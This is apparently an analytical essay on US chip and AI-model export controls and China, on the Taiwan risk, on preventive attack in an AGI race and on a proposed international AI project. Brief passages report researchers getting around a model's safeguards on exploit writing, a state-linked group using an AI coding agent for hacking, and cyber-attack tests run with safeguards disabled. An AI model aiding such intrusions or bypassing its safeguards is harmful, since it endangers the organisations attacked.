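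Since then the United States has both tightened and loosened the controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes an October 2023 package that closed loopholes. In April 2025 the United States banned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls. But in January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of the much more powerful H200 case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

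Enforcement has been patchy. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that chip sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also needed licences, a requirement dating from 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. American firms may have been selling chips to such subsidiaries for more than a year, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026).

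On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended its export controls from chips to AI models. It ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had heard that researchers could get around the safeguards on the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

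The order's legal basis was new. Between 2009 and 2014 the department had advised three times that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The department lifted the order at the end of June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Also in June, OpenAI, under government pressure, initially released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

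Chinese companies had been renting access in other countries to chips they could not import. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

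The November rule also scrapped an unenforced control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. As a result, the United States now restricts chips and chip rentals much more than models.

### Chips for oil, Taiwan for the East Indies

The former diplomat James Rogan drew the parallel with Japan about a week after the first rules came out, in the *Washington Examiner* article "Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer". He cited the historian Chris Miller's remark that semiconductors are to this century what oil and steel were to the last. Rogan wrote that American export controls had led Japan to attack before it lost the means to fight. He thought the new controls were necessary but would bring war with China closer.

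The political scientist Andrew Latham develops the argument further in 19FortyFive's *The U.S.-China War of 2025 Could Begin over Trade and Tariffs*. He argues that China cannot match the American military without catching up in computing and AI, so a slow loss of technology could look to Beijing much as the oil embargo looked to Tokyo. Beijing might then see a quick strike on Taiwan as its only way out. Latham concedes that China is richer than Japan was and more tied into world markets, and he does not expect a war soon.

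A columnist for ThePrint, an Indian news site, uses the same history to warn China's leader, Xi Jinping. Admiral Yamamoto wanted Japan to leave China and break with Germany even while he was planning the attack on Pearl Harbor.

In 2017 China spent $260 billion on importing chips, more than it spent on oil, according to Chartist's *Rode to war*. But the controls cover only a small part of this trade. The think tank Defense Priorities put advanced logic chips at 2% of the world chip market in 2022. These chips matter much more for AI than that share suggests, but 2% of the chip market is hardly comparable to most of a country's oil.

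### How quickly would a shortage hurt?

The November rule could slow Chinese developers within months. Moonshot, a leading developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but the rule could push the launch into 2027. Z.AI was already late, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

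Delays like Moonshot's would add up. If each release brought the same improvement, after two years a developer on a twelve-month cycle would be two releases behind a rival on a six-month cycle. But the slower developer's models would still have improved, whereas Japan's navy would have run out of fuel in that time.

Unlike oil, chips are not consumed when used. The May 2026 guidance let companies keep running chips they had already bought. Suppose two countries start with equal computing power. One can get no new chips and has to retire a fifth of its original stock each year, while the other doubles its computing power every year. After eighteen months, the first has 70% of its original computing power and the second has 2.8 times its own. The second country then has four times as much as the first, mostly because it grew. These rates are only illustrative, and China also makes its own chips.

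Rented chips and remote models are much less durable than chips a country owns. The table compares what a state would be left with.

| What the state loses | How fast the supply can stop | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| Imported oil, 1941 | Within weeks | A reserve that shrinks with use |
| New chips | At the next shipment | The chips it owns, which gradually become outdated |
| Rented chips abroad | About 90 days under the November rule | The models it has already trained |
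| Remote access to a model | Within days, as in June 2026 | Whatever other models it can run itself |

A state that relies on remote access to someone else's model therefore has even less to fall back on than Japan had. China does not depend on American models in this way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the danger is greatest for countries without a leading AI developer, including American allies. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June without warning.

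### Home-made chips, smuggling and cheaper models

Japan could find almost no other source of oil, whereas China has several partial substitutes for American chips. Some early reports of disaster were premature. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the study of CoCom's lessons, collects press descriptions of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, as "crippled" and "decimated" by sanctions from Trump's first term. But Bradford, Li and Waxman note in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that Huawei unveiled a seven-nanometre chip in 2023. Huawei was still well behind TSMC, which was preparing to make three-nanometre chips for Apple.

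Making such chips in large numbers is harder. According to Defense Priorities, China's largest chipmaker had to use a slow, painstaking method to make seven-nanometre chips because it could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2020 Chinese firms produced 5.9% of the chips China used, against an official target of 40%.

Chinese developers have also learned to build strong models with less computing power. The start-up DeepSeek said it had matched ChatGPT using about 2,000 of Nvidia's weaker chips, while OpenAI had reportedly trained ChatGPT on 10,000 of the best. In November 2026 Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (a measure of size) that it says performs as well as models three or four times as large.

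Smuggling also helps China, though probably not enough. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that even sophisticated smuggling networks cannot easily make up for the controls. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the American government and American AI companies are now both clamping down on other methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

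The closest historical match is the American gasoline restriction of July 1940, not the freeze of 1941. Japan found ways around the restriction's octane limit, and the United States eventually moved from controlling goods to controlling money. Chinese companies similarly got around the chip limits by renting chips, and the United States has moved from controlling where chips go to controlling who uses them. The 1940 restrictions strengthened the hardliners in Tokyo but did not lead Japan to attack.

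### Do the armed forces need the chips?

Most weapons do not use the newest chips. Bradford and her co-authors note that the latest American stealth fighter still uses systems with 90-nanometre chips that date from twenty years ago, while a new phone may use three-nanometre ones. China has plenty of factories that can make 28-nanometre chips, so its own industry can supply ordinary military needs. Chinese commanders therefore do not have to fear, as Admiral Nagano did, that their forces will be unable to move in eighteen months.

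The military case for the controls is mainly about future military uses of AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that the Chinese military is working to build AI into autonomous systems, operational planning and battlefield simulations. According to the Cairo Review's essay, however, China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. Both claims can be true, since a military can later adopt a model developed by a civilian company.

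Advanced models probably already matter most in hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers were relying on an American model that Anthropic could withdraw.

China now has a substitute for that as well, though a weaker one. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 with weights that anyone can download. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary user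 might see a smaller gap.

### Could China capture the factories in working order?

Japan needed the Dutch oilfields to resume production within months of an invasion, and its planners had reason to think this was possible. Taiwan's chip factories would be much harder to restart. A US congressional commission concluded in 2021 that uncontrolled shutdowns during an invasion would damage equipment that would take months or years to repair or replace. Foreign suppliers could then refuse to help with that work. Defense Priorities, which quotes the commission, also cites an industry count of at least fifty points in the supply chain where production is concentrated in one region, usually in the United States or an allied country.

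Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, is more hawkish but reaches the same conclusion. He argues that even factories that escaped the bombs would need their Taiwanese workers and the materials, software and engineering help that companies in the United States, Japan and other democracies provide every day.

Some people in China think otherwise. In 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said that if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, "we must seize TSMC". Believing that the factories would work could be just as dangerous even if the belief were false. But the economist was describing a response to sanctions much wider than the chip controls, and one economist's speech is weak evidence of government policy.

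China might also gain from an attack that wrecked Taiwan's chip factories, because the United States could no longer use their chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing might see this as a way to remove the American advantage in AI while also taking Taiwan. Japan had no such motive in 1941, since burning the Dutch oil wells would have left it worse off. This is perhaps the most important reason Taiwan is a more tempting target than the East Indies were.

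Any such attack would be extremely expensive. A RAND study estimated that a year of severe non-nuclear war would reduce China's GDP by 25 to 35% and America's by 5 to 10%. Nuclear weapons would also make a surprise attack on American forces far riskier than Pearl Harbor was. China need not share Japan's fear that losing supplies would leave it unable to defend itself, because its nuclear weapons could deter an invasion even without AI chips.

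Nuclear weapons protect Taiwan less well. Taiwan has none of its own, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight for the island. Chinese leaders might hope that the fear of escalation would keep the Americans out. In October 1941, Japan's leaders considered whether the United States would stay out if Japan attacked the Dutch colonies, and decided not to rely on it.

### Taiwan's chips as a shield or a target

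Taiwan's leaders sometimes call their chip industry a "silicon shield". China and the United States both need the chips, so China has a reason not to attack and the United States has a reason to help Taiwan if China does. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the controls are weakening this shield. If China can no longer buy Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose from disrupting their production, while the United States has as much to lose as before.

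They also think an attack meant to slow American AI would do more harm now than in ten years' time. TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, but it still has to send some of them back to Taiwan for packaging, and the United States is unlikely to have much independence from Taiwan before 2030. Xi has ordered the military to be ready to invade by 2027. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say politics will matter most in any decision over Taiwan, and that China's weak economy and doubts about its army's readiness are reasons for Xi to wait.

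Pottinger thinks that China's dependence on imported chips can deter it from attacking Taiwan, as long as that dependence lasts, because China would have to expect a severe chip shortage if it attacked. He would therefore restrict the machines and components that China needs to build its own chip industry. He would worry less about finished chips, except those for advanced military and surveillance systems. He compares this to keeping China from becoming OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, rather than cutting off its oil.

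These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Both assume that a supply restrains China only while China still receives it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick discuss the best AI chips, which China has largely lost access to, while Pottinger mostly discusses the older chips and equipment that it can still buy. The American controls could be weakening the restraint that came from supplying the best chips while preserving the one that comes from supplying older chips and equipment.

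Defense Priorities doubts that chips would do much to either provoke or deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It argues that China would accept enormous losses to prevent Taiwan's independence, and that if a chip shortage really frightened Beijing, it would wait until it could make its own. The second argument supports Pottinger's policy, since slowing China's progress would lengthen the wait. But in Copeland's theory, China has a reason to protect its supply only if it believes that peace will keep the supply open, and Pottinger's policy could undermine that belief. If Chinese leaders see the United States blocking every route to self-sufficiency, they may conclude that it is preparing for a wider cutoff.

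### What Chinese leaders seem to expect

Xi worried about a cutoff well before October 2022. In a 2018 speech he warned that others still controlled China's "key and core technologies". In 2020 he called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China, to deter anyone from cutting off its supplies. The government had already set a target of making 80% of its own chips by 2030. Pottinger reads this strategy as offensive as well as defensive, and lists countries that China has pressured by restricting trade.

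Chinese companies say they are short of computing power. The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that nobody would deny it, and DeepSeek's chief executive has called access to advanced chips the company's biggest problem. But these are business executives talking about the present, and we can't tell from their statements whether Xi expects the shortage to get worse or thinks falling behind in AI would threaten China's security.

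Powers-Riggs and Bresnick admit that the Chinese system is too opaque to settle this. Beijing may think that American talk of human-level AI is hype. It has put much of its effort into using AI in robots and other applications, which would be an odd choice for a government that expected the first country with human-level AI to dominate the rest. The evidence is much weaker than it is for 1941, when notes were taken as Japan's leaders set out their fears in front of the Emperor.

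China has spent heavily on its own chip industry and has answered American controls by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and many weapons. Japan had no comparable way to retaliate through trade, since its main export to the United States was silk. China's leverage may shrink as other countries develop their own rare-earth supplies, but for now it gives Beijing an option besides yielding or fighting.

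The American reversals should also give China some hope, because leaders who have seen the rules loosen once could reasonably expect it to happen again. Bradford and her co-authors argue that commercial and political pressures at home hold back all sides in the technology contest, and the decision to consider H200 sales fits their argument.

On the other hand, Washington has named nothing China could do to get the controls lifted. In 1941 the United States demanded that Japan leave China, which was humiliating, but Tokyo at least knew what it had to do to end the embargo. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. No Chinese concession could satisfy that goal. Copeland thinks pessimism is most dangerous when leaders believe they can do nothing about its cause, and in this respect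 the chip controls may be more dangerous than the oil embargo.

### Which parts of the comparison survive

The controls do not currently put China in Japan's position. China's forces can fight without the chips, its developers keep improving their models, and China could not expect to run Taiwan's factories after an invasion. A general freeze on Chinese trade and assets, like the sanctions the Chinese economist had in mind, would resemble 1941 much more closely. A cutoff of the older chips used in weapons, cars and power systems would too, if it came before China could make enough of them.

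The window for acting against Taiwan and China's lack of any way to earn back its access are more serious similarities. Both would matter much more if Chinese leaders came to believe AI was about to give the United States a lasting military advantage. The Cairo Review's essay warns that this belief could lead Beijing to act against Taiwan when it would not otherwise have considered doing so. China would then be responding mainly to American progress in AI, which the chip controls only help to protect.

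## Would a state attack to avoid being left behind in AI?

A state might fear a rival's AI even if it had not been cut off from anything. If the first country to build a powerful enough system could dominate all the others, those that were behind might attack to stop it. Analysts at RAND, an American think tank, consider such a war unlikely. Others expect rivals to use sabotage, and some warn that a race would invite attack.

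The debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed human performance at nearly all of them. Rivals fear a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Neither AGI nor superintelligence would automatically give a country that lead.

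### A rival's lead instead of a missing import

In 1941 Japan lost access to oil that its navy could not do without. A state that is behind in AI might feel threatened because a rival was improving faster, even if its own models improved every year and it could buy all the chips it wanted. Reopening trade would not ease that fear, so the leading state would have to slow down, share what it had built or convince others that it would not abuse its lead.

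Japan also feared being left behind, since oil sales alone would not have removed Admiral Nagano's worry about American rearmament. But his staff could count garrisons and aircraft. AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. A government might therefore not know how far behind it was or how long it had left to act.

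### What makes a preventive attack likely

Burdette and Demelash approach the question as one about politics and take rapid technical progress as given. RAND later published a version of their study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes its four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
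- how well an attack, or another preventive strategy, would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

The table applies these variables to Japan and to two states in an AI race.

| | Japan, 1941 | State that is behind | State that gets AGI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift | Predictable within months | Perhaps enormous, but very uncertain | Its lead shrinks as rivals catch up |
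| What attack could achieve | Capture of the oilfields | Delay | A longer monopoly |
| Cost | A long war with a stronger enemy | Retaliation, perhaps nuclear | Retaliation, unless AGI can prevent it |
| Is conflict inevitable? | Most leaders thought so by late November | Depends on what the leading state would do with its lead | Depends on what rivals would do with AGI |

The study finds that the risk of attack is higher if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and highest if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, states that are behind have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

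RAND researchers examined three scenarios in which this pressure might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. They based this judgement on scenarios because no country has been in either position.

### Why the leader might strike first

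The finding reverses the pattern of 1941, when the excluded state attacked and the stronger one wanted no war in the Pacific. It fits the standard theory of preventive war quite well, though. A country with the only AGI would be at the height of its relative power and could expect to decline as others caught up. An article on the website Lawfare suggests that such a country might be able to win a war against everyone else, and so be tempted to attack before its rivals had AGI too. (The article calls this a preemptive attack, but in the terms used here it would be preventive.)

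Uncertainty probably matters too. A state that is behind has to decide whether to attack a project that may fail, or succeed but bring little military advantage. The state that already has AGI knows the technology works, and may have new weapons that lead it to expect fewer losses from an attack.

A state that is behind can also copy the leader instead of fighting. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal or imitate the results, and then try to put the technology to better use. Under that strategy, an attack on American AI development would destroy work that China hoped to learn from.

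A monopolist would have reasons for restraint too. If its lead were decisive, it could protect itself without attacking anyone, and threats might be enough to stop a rival's project. But its rivals could not be sure it would hold back. If they believed that the first country to reach AGI would probably attack them to stay ahead, they would have more reason to stop it from getting there. Leaders who take seriously the danger RAND considers more likely, an attack by a monopolist, are therefore more likely to launch the other kind, an attack to prevent a monopoly.

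### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang take a very different view from RAND's. They describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear stand-off known as mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed, using methods that could range from covert interference to missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position.

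They are at the high end of expert opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and Demelash are at the low end. Part of the gap arises because Burdette and Demelash's working paper is about preventive wars, whereas most sabotage would fall well short of war. Both could be right if states interfered with each other's AI projects for years without firing a shot.

It is more doubtful whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Deterrence works best when everyone can see where the red line is and whether someone has crossed it. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring progress towards AGI precisely. He adds that announcing an exact red line may encourage a rival to go right up to it.

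*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more optimistic about this because it argues that a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply intertwined and often functionally identical. That seems closer to the present situation, in which the same companies and data centres serve ordinary customers and train the strongest models. A rival might then sabotage a commercial project by mistake, or wait too long because it thought a military project was commercial.

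Retaliation in kind may not deter sabotage either. Mueller, citing Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who might gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. Suppose one state is a year away from AGI and its rival is two years away. If each sets the other back by two years, they are three and four years away, so the rival is still behind but has put off its defeat by two years. To deter the rival, the leader would have to threaten something worse than equal damage to the rival's AI industry, and the rival might doubt that the leader would go that far over sabotage.

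*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war as a way to control AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

### Why a race could invite attack

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if these assumptions hold, China and Russia would have to regard an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk war to stop it.

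They see three ways in which a state could race without running a significant risk of war:

- Its rivals do not realise how important superintelligence is, which contradicts one of the assumptions behind the race.
- It keeps the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale.
- Its rivals think they can win, which requires a close race that the state itself might lose.

The last condition implies that a large lead may not be safe, because a rival with no hope of catching up has the most reason to attack.

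Katzke and Futerman also explain why a rival might attack a nuclear-armed state. The rival could hope to remove the leader's advantage by destroying enough of its AI infrastructure, without having to win an all-out war. It could also hope that the fighting would stay limited because neither side wanted a nuclear war. An attack without nuclear weapons might look safer and therefore be more likely. The rival would have to attack before the superintelligence was finished, since it could do little afterwards if the leader's advantage were decisive.

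They argue that anyone who uses their assumptions to justify a race must also accept the danger, but they do not argue that the assumptions are true. This works well as a criticism of racing but is weaker as a forecast, because the conditions for superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage are demanding. By their own account, it would have to improve military power very suddenly and overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up with projects of their own.

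### Would nuclear weapons still protect the state that is behind?

James Fearon, whose work on bargaining and war came up earlier, doubts that AGI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the owner of an AGI would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or build an almost perfect defence against them.

A disarming first strike would require finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could fully rehearse, and the enemy could add decoys. Fearon does not think even an AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. A perfect defence would be even harder, because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. A state that lost faith in its missiles could try to smuggle small nuclear devices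 into the enemy's country.

Some writers reply that humans cannot guess what a superintelligence could do. Fearon answers that some limits would still apply. For example, if a general chose a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, no machine could know the result until the order went out. This argument is persuasive for single decisions, but it doesn't show how well enormous numbers of better sensors and weapons would work together. Rendall and colleagues put more weight on the uncertainty and compare people speculating about superintelligence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

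Fearon uses North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States, to show what nuclear weapons can do. Without an ally to defend it, a country that small would once have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion too dangerous, however much richer the United States is or becomes. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

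If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race could still defend its independence, so it would have much less reason to attack beforehand. Powell's rule about shifts in power supports the same conclusion. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, only a shift of more than 100 percentage points in one side's chance of winning would cause a war, which is impossible. A nuclear war could easily be that destructive, so by this rule leaders would start a preventive war against a nuclear power only if they expected to avoid full retaliation.

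The argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, which AGI could leave badly exposed. Fearon also accepts that the leader in AI might be better able to seize territory that its opponent did not regard as vital. He thinks that in an intense crisis, each side's fear that the other might strike first is more dangerous than a planned attack without warning.

### Would leaders believe in a decisive advantage?

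Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect AGI to do, whether or not they are right. Even if no AGI could disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack because it believed a rival's AGI would soon be able to.

Whether an attack seems worthwhile depends heavily on what a government believes. Suppose it thinks its rival has a chance *q* of gaining a decisive advantage if left alone, and that an attack would reduce that chance by a fraction *s*. If it considers nuclear war and domination by its rival equally bad, and ignores all other drawbacks of attacking, it would see attacking as the better choice when it puts the risk that an attack leads to nuclear war below *sq*/(1 − (1 − *s*)*q*).

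| Chance of a decisive advantage if left alone | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war if attack cuts that chance by half | Highest acceptable risk if attack cuts it by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 67% | 29% |

The bottom row is the most worrying because a government that felt almost certain to lose would accept a large risk of nuclear war even for an attack that would probably fail, much as Japan's leaders accepted a war that many of them expected to lose. The figures depend heavily on the assumption that nuclear war and domination are equally bad. If nuclear war seemed twice as bad, the 67% would fall to 25%.

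Rendall and colleagues think disbelief in superintelligence makes preventive war less likely for now. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers will probably dismiss it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war to stop a rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

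This kind of protection could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think AI may already have begun to speed up its own development, since AI coding agents are now crucial to building new systems. American politicians have begun to describe the race as decisive. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Such statements may be partly for show, but a rival could take them as evidence of what the United States expects to gain.

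Officials who believe AI could give one country a decisive lead may well want to act on that belief. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised an imaginary US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is only indirect evidence of what a real government would do.

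China's beliefs are harder to judge. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American AI policy institute IAPS, expects China to follow American AI development closely, because American projects are unlikely to be secure enough to keep out Chinese spies. But it also says that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could notice the danger late and have little time to respond except by force.

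Better information about a rival's AI progress would not necessarily make an attack less likely. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than AGI itself, since governments may misjudge one another. Delaney warns in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a country which learns more about a rival's progress might become more worried. Which of them is right probably depends on what governments already believe, since openness would calm one that was overestimating its rival and alarm one that was underestimating it.

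Some of the fear of being left behind may be exaggerated. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, argues that the military advantages of getting AGI first are easy to overstate. Enemies adapt, and even a perfect intelligence would face the problems that make decisive victory rare in wars between great powers. If policymakers agreed, they would have little reason for a preventive attack.

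### Seizing, destroying or threatening data centres

An attacker might want to seize what its rival has, destroy it, or threaten it to change the rival's policy. Japan went to war mainly to seize oil, but the data centres that train and run AI models are very different targets from oil fields.

| Aim | Dutch oilfields, 1941 | A rival's data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Seize | Japan's main aim | Almost impossible inside a nuclear power |
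| Destroy | Pointless, since Japan needed the oil | Possible in part, but mostly buys time |
| Coerce | Japan moved into Indochina to frighten the Dutch into selling | Possible, but hard to check that the rival has complied |

No country could expect to occupy data centres inside the United States or China. It would also have little need to, because the most valuable thing in them is the trained model, which, unlike an oilfield, can be stolen by copying it. Some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any AI lead short-lived. If so, a state that was behind would do better to steal models than to attack.

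Destroying a rival's data centres is more feasible, since large ones are hard to hide or move. But this would probably delay the rival rather than stop it, because it would still have its researchers and any models stored elsewhere. Suppose the rival's computing power doubles every year. Destroying half of it would set the rival back one year, and destroying nine-tenths would set it back a little over three. It might recover faster if its chip suppliers and power stations were intact.

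An attacker also has to choose between doing more damage and avoiding blame. Mueller says that it would take much more than a few small physical strikes to cripple the extensive American AI industry, and that nobody could bomb its data centres anonymously. An attack on that scale could bring retaliation from the whole American military, including its nuclear forces. A covert attack would be easier to deny but would probably do less damage. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

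The leading state can make its AI programme even harder to destroy. RAND's study of preventive attack recommends dispersed, protected and duplicated data centres, so that progress does not depend on a few sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Resilience conflicts with the logic of mutual sabotage, in which each side feels safer because it knows it can stop the other. A state that protected its data centres completely might appear to be preparing to pull far ahead. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot fully protect its AI while also leaving it vulnerable enough to reassure rivals.

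Coercion would require less destruction. A state could threaten a rival's data centres, or damage one to show it was serious, and demand that the rival stop a project. But a government that agreed to stop training an AI model might continue somewhere else, and the first state might never know. Japan, by contrast, could not have hidden a refusal to withdraw its troops from China in 1941. Coercion therefore seems more promising for demands that are easy to check, such as an end to the fighting in a war that has already begun.

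Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might threaten or attack the other's AI industry to force concessions or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, because of the island's chip factories. Governments would find it much easier to justify bombing data centres during a war than in peacetime. They may therefore be more likely to strike data centres in a war over territory than in a surprise attack meant only to stop a rival from reaching AGI.

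## When would a threat of exclusion from shared AI deter, and when would it provoke?

A threat to exclude a state from shared AI will deter it only if obeying the rules preserves its access. A state that expects its partners to shut it out anyway has no reason to comply, and may do better to attack while it still can. Nobody has yet built such a shared AI system, so any answer has to rely on proposals, research on other threats and illustrative numbers.

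### A project that could shut states out

A *shared AI capability* is an advanced AI system, or the computing power behind it, that several states own or use jointly under agreed terms. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a concrete plan for one and includes a draft treaty. The plan is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

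The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Members would agree not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval.

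A country outside the project would be in good standing if it kept to the same training limit and had not launched cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. It could then use some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would get none of this. The draft does not explain how the project would expel a member, but enforcement would require a two-thirds vote.

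A state excluded as punishment would lose both the shared AI and the sovereignty promise, in which the other states agree not to use that AI against it. Losing both would give it a much stronger reason to fight than losing trade alone.

Forethought based the plan on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed members with another 12.5% to support important decisions. Intelsat reached every continent within five years. A country shut out of it would have had worse telephone and television links, but would hardly have feared for its independence. Forethought accepts that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses.

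### When compliance pays

Monteiro, who co-developed the hold-up model, wrote in a short commentary that America's opponents must believe they will be punished "if and only if they defy us". The threat must therefore come with an assurance that they won't be punished if they comply.

The numbers from Copeland's trade example can illustrate how much depends on whether a member that complies might still be excluded, though they are not estimates for any real state. Suppose access to the shared AI is worth 110 to a member, exclusion leaves it with 85, and an attack is worth 95. Suppose also that the member could not attack successfully after losing access, so it has to decide beforehand. If *x* is the chance that the others exclude it even though it complies, staying in the project is worth 110 − 25*x*.

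| Chance of exclusion despite compliance | Value of staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107.5 | Stay |
| 0.6 | 95 | No difference |
| 0.7 | 92.5 | Attack |

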